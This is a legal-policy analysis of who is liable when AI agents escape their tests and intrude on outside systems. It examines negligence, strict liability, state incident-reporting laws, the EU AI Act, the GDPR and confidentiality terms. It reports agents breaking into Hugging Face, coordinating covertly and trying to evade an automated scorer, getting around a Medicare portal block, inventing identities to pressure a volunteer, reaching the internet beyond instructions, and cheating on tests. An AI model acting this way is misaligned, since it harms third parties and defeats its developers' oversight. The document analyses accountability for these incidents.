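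The following figures for Larkfield are invented. Tracing and contacting the wholesaler would cost $2,000. Without a warning, there is a 5 per cent chance that a criminal will use the passwords to steal $400,000. A prompt warning would reduce that chance to 1 per cent, and the expected loss would fall from $20,000 to $4,000. Staying silent would be careless, because spending $2,000 would reduce the expected loss by $16,000.

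The same test can show how hard Larkfield should have looked for the escape. Suppose that reading three months of transcripts by hand would cost $500,000. Larkfield estimates a 10 per cent chance that the readers would find an escape, in which case prompt warnings would save the victims $2 million. The expected benefit is $200,000, so Larkfield may reasonably decide against the review. An automated scan that would catch half of such escapes has an expected benefit of $100,000, so Larkfield should run it if it costs $50,000.

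Suppose three of Larkfield's competitors then announce that they have found intrusions in their own records. Larkfield raises its estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, and the expected benefit of reading the transcripts rises to $800,000. Larkfield must now, in August, do a search that was optional in June, even though the model and the cost of the search are the same. Wil-Rich was in a similar position once it knew what Deere was doing.

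Courts rarely have such exact numbers. Under the standard Californian instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors simply decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is still useful because it includes a stranger's loss in full, even if the developer would never have to bear it.

### Strict liability for the escape

Some scholars and legislators would make developers pay for the harm their models do even if they were careful. Courts already impose strict liability on people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. Judges and juries would then not need to interpret the latest research to decide what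 reasonable care requires. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, so a claim over stolen data is far from certain to succeed.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that negligence law leaves a gap that only strict liability can fill. Ramakrishnan quotes Weil's claim that some harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil thinks that in such cases a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil also thinks that because AI models are opaque, it will be hard to prove that more testing would have prevented an injury.

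Ramakrishnan replies that running a model that nobody can make safe may itself be careless. Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, reasoned similarly in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot play without creating a substantial risk. This seems to state the law correctly, though judges may hesitate to condemn a whole line of research. The dispute matters less for the escapes of 2026, because many of the missing precautions were ordinary. Anthropic, for example, could have checked whether its test machines were online.

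Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence, with a wider duty for economic and emotional injury and a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. Under that doctrine, a claimant could reach a jury by showing that a model had behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, without other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The doctrine would help victims who cannot see how a developer ran its tests. But it concerns the escape itself, so a claimant would still need separate evidence that the developer had unreasonably failed to warn.

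One of Ramakrishnan's arguments against strict liability is that it gives a developer no financial reason to limit damage beyond what it can pay. For example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets might be able to release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so the safer option has no financial advantage. Under negligence, choosing the safer option might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. The argument also applies to warnings, because a strictly liable developer that already owes more than it owns saves nothing by warning people who could still be harmed.

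### The state laws and bills

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). Under the law's text (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. The law creates no new duty to warn. The defence it removed was never much use in a failure-to-warn claim, because people, not the model, decide whether to send a warning.

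Two bills elsewhere go much further. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (A8833, 2025). The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) uses much of the same wording. Both bills exclude defamation.

| | New York A8833 | Rhode Island H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be liable | Developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system |
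| Who could claim | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| What the model must have done | Something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it | The same |
| What must be true of users and of firms that modified the model | They did not intend the conduct and could not reasonably have anticipated it | They did not intend the conduct or cause it through negligence |
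| Developer's defences | The model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or it merely performed worse than its user expected | The same two, which would also defeat claims under existing law |

Neither bill would let a developer argue that an AI cannot have a mental state. If a person behaving the same way would have acted intentionally, the court would presume that the model did too, unless the developer persuaded the court otherwise.

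H8052 was introduced and sent to a Rhode Island House committee on February 27, 2026, according to *RI H8052* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A8833 went to an Assembly committee on January 7, according to the same site.

Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored an earlier version of the Rhode Island bill. Gu told What's Up Newp (2025) that it focused narrowly on accidental harm, when an AI does something its user never intended. Gilrein (2026), opposing H8052 for the technology trade group TechNet, objected that liability regardless of how careful a company is removes the incentive to invest in safety. The objection is unconvincing as a general claim, because a company that pays for every accident saves money by preventing them. Ramakrishnan's bankruptcy example is a better argument, but it applies only to enormous losses.

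The bills apply awkwardly to escapes from a developer's own tests. Read literally, they make a developer that runs a test the model's user as well. Under the New York bill, strict liability would not apply if the user could reasonably have anticipated the model's conduct. The developer could therefore defend itself by arguing that it should have anticipated the escape, but this would help the victim prove negligence instead. The Rhode Island bill has a similar problem when the developer's own negligence caused the escape.

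The Rhode Island defences could also protect a developer that fails to warn. Suppose an agent sends a clinic's files to the wrong address through a mistake that even a careful human might have made. The developer finds out and tells nobody, and a month later someone uses the files for blackmail. The bill's defences also apply to common law liability, so the developer might escape a claim for failing to warn because the agent's mistake was excusable. Legislators could fix this by limiting the defences to claims about the model's own conduct.

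### Why silence would matter less

Under strict liability for the escape, the wholesaler could recover its loss without proving when Larkfield learned of the leak or what a warning would have achieved. The owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package could also claim for harm done during the hour when no warning could have reached them. Larkfield's silence would still be relevant to punitive damages, and perhaps to whether the loss was too remote from the escape.

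Strict liability gives a developer some reason to warn, because the developer must pay for whatever harm the warning fails to prevent. But it pays only if the victim finds out whom to sue. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the wholesaler would lose $400,000 if nobody warned it and $100,000 if Larkfield did. If Larkfield warns, it pays $100,000. If it stays silent, it pays $400,000 when the wholesaler traces the loss to it and nothing otherwise. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of being traced is below 25 per cent. Adding $600,000 in punitive damages for deliberate silence would lower that threshold to 10 per cent.

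The chance that a developer will be traced may well be low. RubyGems knew from the first day that it was under attack, but OpenAI was identified only four months later, by outside researchers. Strict liability therefore cannot replace a duty to warn, even if it would compensate victims more reliably when they know who harmed them.

### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for dangers, because what they find could prove that they knew of a risk and expose them to punitive damages. Manufacturers of toxic substances have had the same reason not to look, but regulators force many of them to test and disclose. AI developers in the United States face much less supervision.

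Strict liability would not remove a developer's temptation to stay silent. Ramakrishnan thinks it could strengthen that temptation, because any evidence that a model caused harm would then cost its developer more.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its exposure and make insurance easier to get. But a company has less incentive to search for old escapes than to record good practice, because the search may show that it missed an earlier intrusion, even if it also shows that the company is diligent now.

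The events of 2026 give some support to both views. Anthropic searched its transcripts, and later widened the search, without waiting for a victim to complain. But OpenAI has had to deny that its legal team discouraged investigation.

Under the common-law doctrine of constructive knowledge, if a reasonable developer would have searched for an intrusion, a court treats the defendant as knowing what that search would have found, so the defendant gains nothing by not looking. But courts apply the rule years later, and only if a victim has identified the developer and the logs still exist. Developers also can't be sure in advance how much searching is enough. Judges may be too harsh, because an intrusion looks obvious in a transcript once someone has pointed it out.

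Legislators could instead offer a safe harbour, which protects companies from some liability if they meet certain conditions. Kierans and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators, as a model for encouraging AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the danger. A cap would also leave victims to bear any loss above the limit, although they had no say in the test. A fairer safe harbour would spare a developer punitive damages if it searched regularly and warned victims promptly, but would still make the developer pay for the harm.

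A direct legal duty to search would do the most to solve the problem, because a regulator could enforce it before anyone was hurt. Ramakrishnan calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. For escapes, a regulator could require an automated scan of every run that had internet access, and human review of anything suspicious. Requiring people to read every run would be unworkable, since OpenAI had billions to examine. The regulator would also have to require developers to keep the logs, or they could avoid the duty by deleting them.

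### Lawsuits so far

No victim appears to have sued a developer over the escapes of 2026, and no prosecutor appears to have brought charges. Hugging Face did contact the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. Porcaro wrote in July that someone would eventually test strict liability for AI in court.

Most of the lawsuits that American courts have begun to hear allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves or others. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argues that it took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. These disputes involve people who were using a chatbot, so even a final judgment would give little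 guidance on what a developer owes a stranger whose server its model has entered.

The lack of lawsuits over escapes is weak evidence that such claims would fail. Some victims may not have sued because much of the known harm consisted of copied data and staff time, which negligence law compensates poorly. Others learned only in September who was responsible. American states usually give claimants at least a year to sue for negligence, and often longer.

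## Incident reports required by statute

A victim can sue only after suffering a loss and finding out who caused it. Legislators can require developers to report an escape even if no one has suffered a loss. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on reporting AI incidents. But the American laws are so narrow that they would not cover most escapes like those of 2026, and none of the laws, including the EU's, clearly requires a developer to tell the people at risk.

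### The three state laws

The state laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model that took less computing power to train is outside the duty to report, however capable it is. The text of California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same list:

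1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

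A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data could count if the loss exceeded $1 billion, even though the common-law rule on prior conduct excludes such data.

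The known escapes of 2026 did not kill or injure anyone, and no known loss came close to $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply to them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
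| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
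| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only California's law was in force when the incidents of 2026 happened. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6. Under the Illinois law, large developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's section on incident reports has no later start date, so it should take effect when the law does, in January 2027.

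New York's governor had wanted to give developers 15 days to report, as California does, and to require reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. State legislators won a 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The trigger may matter more than the deadline, because a developer can spend weeks working out what its agents did. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12. If that had been a critical safety incident, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by about August 15. Under California's wording, OpenAI could have argued that it had not discovered an incident until its staff confirmed one.

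A reporting deadline does not start for a developer that has not read its logs. The New York and Illinois triggers depend on what the developer has actually learned, so they are weaker here than the common-law rule on constructive knowledge, which also counts what it would have learned by looking. The laws cover searching only indirectly, by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. A large developer that failed to scan its transcripts would break the law if its framework promised scanning, but might not if the framework was vague.

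The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large ones.

### The deception category and Hugging Face

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compare the Hugging Face breach with each element of the deception category and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

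For this requirement to apply, the models must have deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think it may be enough that the models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But bypassing restrictions is not obviously the same as deceiving the people who set them. The models may have just used every available means to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

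The evidence of deception has since become stronger. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) draws on the investigations that followed in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the agents tried to evade the automated scorer that graded their work. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that a scorer measures performance and is not part of the company's controls or monitoring.

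The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking ability on a specific task in a controlled setting, and as far as they know, nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company.

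Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute's wording better. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer, and a hacking test is not designed to elicit deception. KQED's account includes a test that fits the exclusion much more closely. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, to escape from a closed system and send a message once it was out. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher arguably had not asked for. If KQED were right that a hacking test is enough, a developer could avoid reporting many escapes simply because they began during a test.

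The hardest element to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries. It fell far short of an event that kills 50 people. A regulator could answer that the statutory test depends on what the incident demonstrates rather than how much damage it did. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. That argument is reasonable, but it would be hard to penalise a developer that rejected it in good faith.

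A report is due only if every element is present, so doubt about any one of them makes it less likely that a report was required. To take invented figures, a lawyer might put the chance of deception at 60 per cent, the chance that the exclusion does not apply at 80 per cent, and the chance of increased catastrophic risk at 40 per cent. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report is only about 19 per cent. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot settle such questions without an investigation, which the report is meant to start.

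The other escapes fit the category even less well. The agent in the Medicare case got around the portal's block, not one of OpenAI's. In the test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer, but it was deceiving a stranger, not its developer. The German wiki comes closer, because the agents there exchanged ways around OpenAI's restrictions. It would still be hard to show that thousands of junk posts on a programmers' website demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

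An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to KQED. The public cannot easily check whether OpenAI also filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class intended for the most capable models. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities as appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that American companies also have this duty if they place their models on the European market.

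The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is wider than the American one. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an agent that copied a clinic's patient files might cause a serious incident even if nobody was hurt. If an agent copied only source code, it would have to cause serious harm to property for the event to count as a serious incident.

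The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" allows. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines in its ninth commitment. They run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
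| A serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Developers must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

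The code and the American laws treat self-exfiltration differently. If a model copied its weights to a stranger's server and hurt nobody, a developer that had signed the code would have five days to report it. In California, the same event would not be reportable as a weights incident, because that category requires death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report it only if it also met every element of the deception category.

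The code is voluntary, but developers that do not follow it must show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means (European Union, 2024, Article 55). The Commission has also published a reporting form based on the code (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). It has tried to reassure companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

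The fines can be much larger than in the United States. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power on August 2, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI identified its models as the intruders at Hugging Face.

### Models that are not yet on the market

Most of the escapes happened during testing, when the European duty may not apply. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so they think the Act might offer little help.

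There is an argument that developers must report incidents even before a model is released. Developers that sign the code agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count that lifecycle from the start of the main training run, which can be long before anyone can buy access to the model. But guidelines and a voluntary code cannot override the Act, and a developer facing a large fine would rely on the exclusion.

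An escaped agent's actions probably do not count as "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not exclude from the Act. The agent is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI had set out to test a model on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's use of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach, weakens its position. According to a news report that Perez cites, GPT-5.6 was released around July 9, two days before the intrusion began. If the model was on sale in Europe by then, it is much harder to describe its actions as pre-market activity.

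The Commission could settle the question but has not yet done so. Its draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers only high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and not the duty in Article 55. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the German wiki, although the harm there was minor. The company may read its duty broadly, or it may only have wanted to avoid a dispute over whether a report was required.

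### Rules that wait for harm

Three of the four American categories apply only after someone has suffered harm, and the European definition is not much better. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied what such rules miss. They borrowed from rules in fields such as public health and finance to draw up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, and whether it was a near miss. They also list a few dangers, including loss of the developer's control, that call for an immediate response even without confirmed harm.

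The researchers then worked through ten incidents as if in an emergency drill. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step, and based on which evidence available at the time. They also varied some of the facts to see when the answer would change. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted a full international response, two warranted an alert, and three warranted neither.

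One of the alerts concerned a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. Security researchers got in within three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was fairly low, but a criminal with the same access could have done far more. The incident qualified as a near miss, though it would not have qualified under a rule that required severe harm.

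The other alert concerned an incident closer to an escape. An AI coding agent had researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. A reporting duty is of little use in such a case unless the developer can recognise its own model's behaviour.

Gomez and colleagues' most important point is that the developer often sees the dangerous event but not the harm, which happens on someone else's systems. Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model posted a dental wholesaler's passwords online, would know that the passwords had been posted but not about a later theft. The wholesaler would see the theft but might never learn how the thief got in. If Larkfield had to report only after confirmed harm, it would be waiting for information it has no way of getting. Gomez and colleagues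 contrast such a requirement with the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

The study also criticises laws that treat each incident separately. The EU's digital resilience rules for financial firms require them to combine incidents that share a root cause, but the American definition of catastrophic risk refers to damage from "a single incident". OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems and the German wiki in May, and broke into Hugging Face in July. If these events had a common cause, an official who saw the May incidents together in June would have had a better reason to intervene than one who saw a few complaints about spam.

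The study slightly overstates what SB 53 requires developers to report. It quotes a clause that counts stolen weights if they lead to property damage, as well as death or injury, but that wording comes from the law's protections for whistleblowers. The reporting clause covers stolen weights only if they result in death or bodily injury.

Ten incidents are too few to show how often the laws would fail. The researchers chose them to cover different kinds of danger, and they accept that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. They also assessed the incidents against their own criteria rather than applying each law to each one. But the argument about what a developer can see does not depend on the sample, and the escapes of 2026 support it. Anthropic could see from its transcripts that a model had taken credentials, but only the affected companies could tell whether anyone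 had misused them.

### Where the reports go

Under all the state laws, incident reports go to officials, so even a perfect definition of a reportable incident would not ensure that the victim heard about it. A report must contain the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting systems in all three states also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model. No state requires the report to name the affected party, so Larkfield could comply fully while describing the wholesaler as "a third-party company".

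The officials who receive the report have no clear duty to pass it on either. California and Illinois allow them to send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. New York allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities". A state hospital might learn of its own breach this way, but none of the three laws lists private companies as recipients. A company could not request the report either, because all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. The annual summaries that the agencies must publish will be anonymous, and the first are not due until January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

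The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life has the same weakness. If a model changed the settings on a hospital's drug dispensers, the developer would have to tell an appropriate authority within a day. The developer might well call the hospital too, and the police presumably would, but the statute does not require it. Officials who receive a report also gain no power to halt the model. Perez finds that state AI laws impose duties such as reporting and disclosure without giving anyone authority to stop a running system.

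Article 55 of the EU AI Act similarly names only the AI Office and national authorities as recipients of incident reports, and it treats what they receive as confidential. Because developers must also report corrective measures, an official might ask whether the developer had warned the victim, but the official would not have to.

A published framework might help in the United States. If a large developer's framework said it would warn affected parties when responding to a critical safety incident, the developer would have to keep that promise or face a penalty. The promise would cover only the few incidents that meet the definition, unless the developer made it broader. Victims could not enforce it, because only the state attorney general can seek a penalty, but they would keep any claims they have under other law, including negligence.

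### Data-breach law

Laws on data breaches require companies to tell the people affected, so they are an obvious place to look for a duty to warn. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The controller must do this without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Under Article 34, it must also tell the individuals concerned if the risk to them is high.

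When a model breaks into a company, that company is normally the controller of its customers' data, so it must report the breach. But its deadline starts only when it becomes aware of the breach. Suppose that one of Larkfield's agents copies patient files from a Belgian clinic on May 1. Larkfield discovers this in its logs on June 1 and writes to the clinic on July 11. The clinic confirms the breach that day and notifies the authority on July 14. The clinic has met its deadline, but the authority learns of the intrusion 74 days after it happened, and the patients may learn of it even later. Forty of those days passed between Larkfield's discovery and its letter to the clinic.

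The law works better when the victim detects the intrusion itself. Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems without OpenAI's help, so any deadline it had under the GDPR did not depend on a message from OpenAI. The fourth incident Anthropic disclosed is more worrying, because a model had read personal information at another organisation in January and Anthropic found the incident only in August. If that organisation was subject to the GDPR and had noticed nothing, its 72-hour reporting period would have started at least six months late.

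The GDPR requires a processor, which is a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf, to notify the controller of a breach without undue delay. A cloud provider that discovers a leak therefore has to tell its customer. But a developer whose agent has broken into a clinic's systems was not handling data on the clinic's behalf, so it may not have to warn the clinic, even though a contractor hired by the clinic clearly would.

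The developer might also become a controller. KC and colleagues argue that responsibility should fall on those who set the purposes and means of the activity in which the agents were used. On this view, OpenAI might have had its own duty to notify an authority when its agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public repository. It might also have had to tell the individuals concerned if the risk to them was high. This reading is plausible, but no court appears to have applied it to an escaped model. Even if it is right, Articles 33 and 34 would not require a developer acting as controller to tell the organisation that first held the data.

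Breach law also covers only personal data. It would not have required anyone to tell the German wiki's operator who was filling the site with posts, or to warn a company that an agent had copied its source code. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but has no similar rule for the developer of the model that hacked them.

### Wider reporting and the case against it

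Arnold and Llerena want laws to require reports before harm occurs. They argue that developers should have to report the theft of a model, the loss of control over it, and other events likely to change what officials know about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would send a brief report for this wide class of events and a detailed one for a narrower class. The law would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Officials could demand details such as how long the developer took to detect a breach and how quickly it alerted the affected parties.

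New York nearly adopted a wider rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its governor signed in December 2025 covered the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that it covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request. These events counted only if they suggested that the model could cause critical harm, so lawyers could still have disputed whether an event counted, but the developer would not have had to find deception as well. The final version, signed in March, replaced this list with California's.

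The most practical objection to wider reporting is that if developers had to report every surprising act, a small state office could receive thousands of reports and overlook the few that mattered. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, a result Arnold and Llerena themselves cite. Arnold and Llerena would let officials narrow the rules as they learned which events were routine, and let developers report many incidents periodically instead of one at a time.

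Reporting can also distract the engineers who are trying to contain the problem. A short notice at the start, with a fuller account after the emergency, would largely meet this objection. A developer may also look less carefully if everything it finds creates paperwork. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this danger where a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and would set minimum standards for the assessment so that companies could not skip it. They would also allow anonymous and combined reports. That might encourage candour, but regulators could not use an anonymous report to check whether a particular victim had been warned.

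California's legislature said it exempted these reports from public-records requests because their details could help attackers if they leaked. That risk justifies storing the reports securely, but it is a poor reason to keep the facts from the owner of the flawed system.

Political support for a wider duty may also be lacking. California's governor vetoed an earlier, more demanding bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and signed Wiener's SB 53 only after Wiener had softened it to overcome industry resistance. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong and had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. But legislators have since seen several real escapes, which may make a broader definition easier to defend.

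California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the two classes of developer. The law does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so the review will not fix that definition. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws, but their first reports are due in 2028 and 2029.

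Australia may act sooner. Information Age reported in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the Australian government was planning tougher rules. The Medicare breach is a useful test for any draft law. A law that copied California's definition would not have covered it, because it injured nobody and the agent got around the portal's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. A law that required reports only to a central regulator might still have left Services Australia waiting for someone to forward the report.

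Arnold and Llerena would give governments the power to pass information to vulnerable companies. That would help when a flaw affects thousands of organisations and the developer cannot identify them all. When the victim's name is already in the developer's logs, going through an agency only adds delay. Legislators could instead extend the GDPR's rule for processors, so that a developer must notify a system's owner without undue delay after learning that its model has entered the system without permission.

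Most objections to wider reporting have little force against this narrower duty. The developer would send the message to one recipient, who could act on it, and would not add to a regulator's backlog. It would not have to decide whether its model had been deceptive or what the incident implied about catastrophic risk. The developer might still have an incentive not to search its logs, so legislators would need to add a duty to search. They would also need to exempt trivial contacts, such as when an agent exceeds a website's request limit.

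## Confidentiality owed to operators, users and partners

A law requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their model enters might conflict with the developers' existing confidentiality promises. The record of what an agent did may contain an operator's instructions, a user's private messages or an evaluation partner's test, which the developer has usually agreed to keep secret. These promises are rarely a good reason for silence, because the system's owner mostly needs to know what happened on that system.

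### What developers have promised

Developers make their strictest confidentiality promises in contracts with businesses. Under an undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, whatever a customer and its users put into the service or get out of it is confidential. OpenAI may disclose confidential information "to the extent required by law", provided it makes reasonable efforts to tell the customer beforehand. An archived version of Anthropic's business terms contains a similar exception for laws and court orders. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which apply to schools, also treat customer content as confidential.

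The confidentiality clause in OpenAI's terms has no exception for safety. The terms do let the company suspend a customer's access to prevent a credible risk of harm to a third party, so it could stop an agent that was breaking into someone else's server. It is less clear that the company could then tell the server's owner about the break-in.

The clause, read literally, might even cover the break-in. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy defines a model's outputs as "responses and actions". If a court read OpenAI's business terms the same way, a list of the commands an agent ran on the stranger's server would be the customer's confidential information. A judge would probably resist that result, since customers have no legitimate interest in hiding from a company what happened on its own machines.

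The exception for disclosures "required by law" is also hard to rely on. It covers a warning that negligence law obliges a developer to give, but the developer's lawyers can't be sure that such an obligation exists, so they can't be sure that the contract allows the warning. A mistake could be expensive. OpenAI's terms generally cap each side's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, which might include deliberately disclosing a customer's data. A statute requiring developers to notify system owners would remove both doubts.

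Consumers get weaker promises of confidentiality than businesses do. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the consumer privacy policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026. The policy lets Anthropic share personal data with authorities "or other third parties" when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That would cover a warning to a private company about stolen passwords. The policy excludes content that Anthropic processes for business customers. Anthropic therefore seems freer to warn a stranger when a consumer's agent escapes than when a business's does, although the consumer's secrets are likely to be more intimate.

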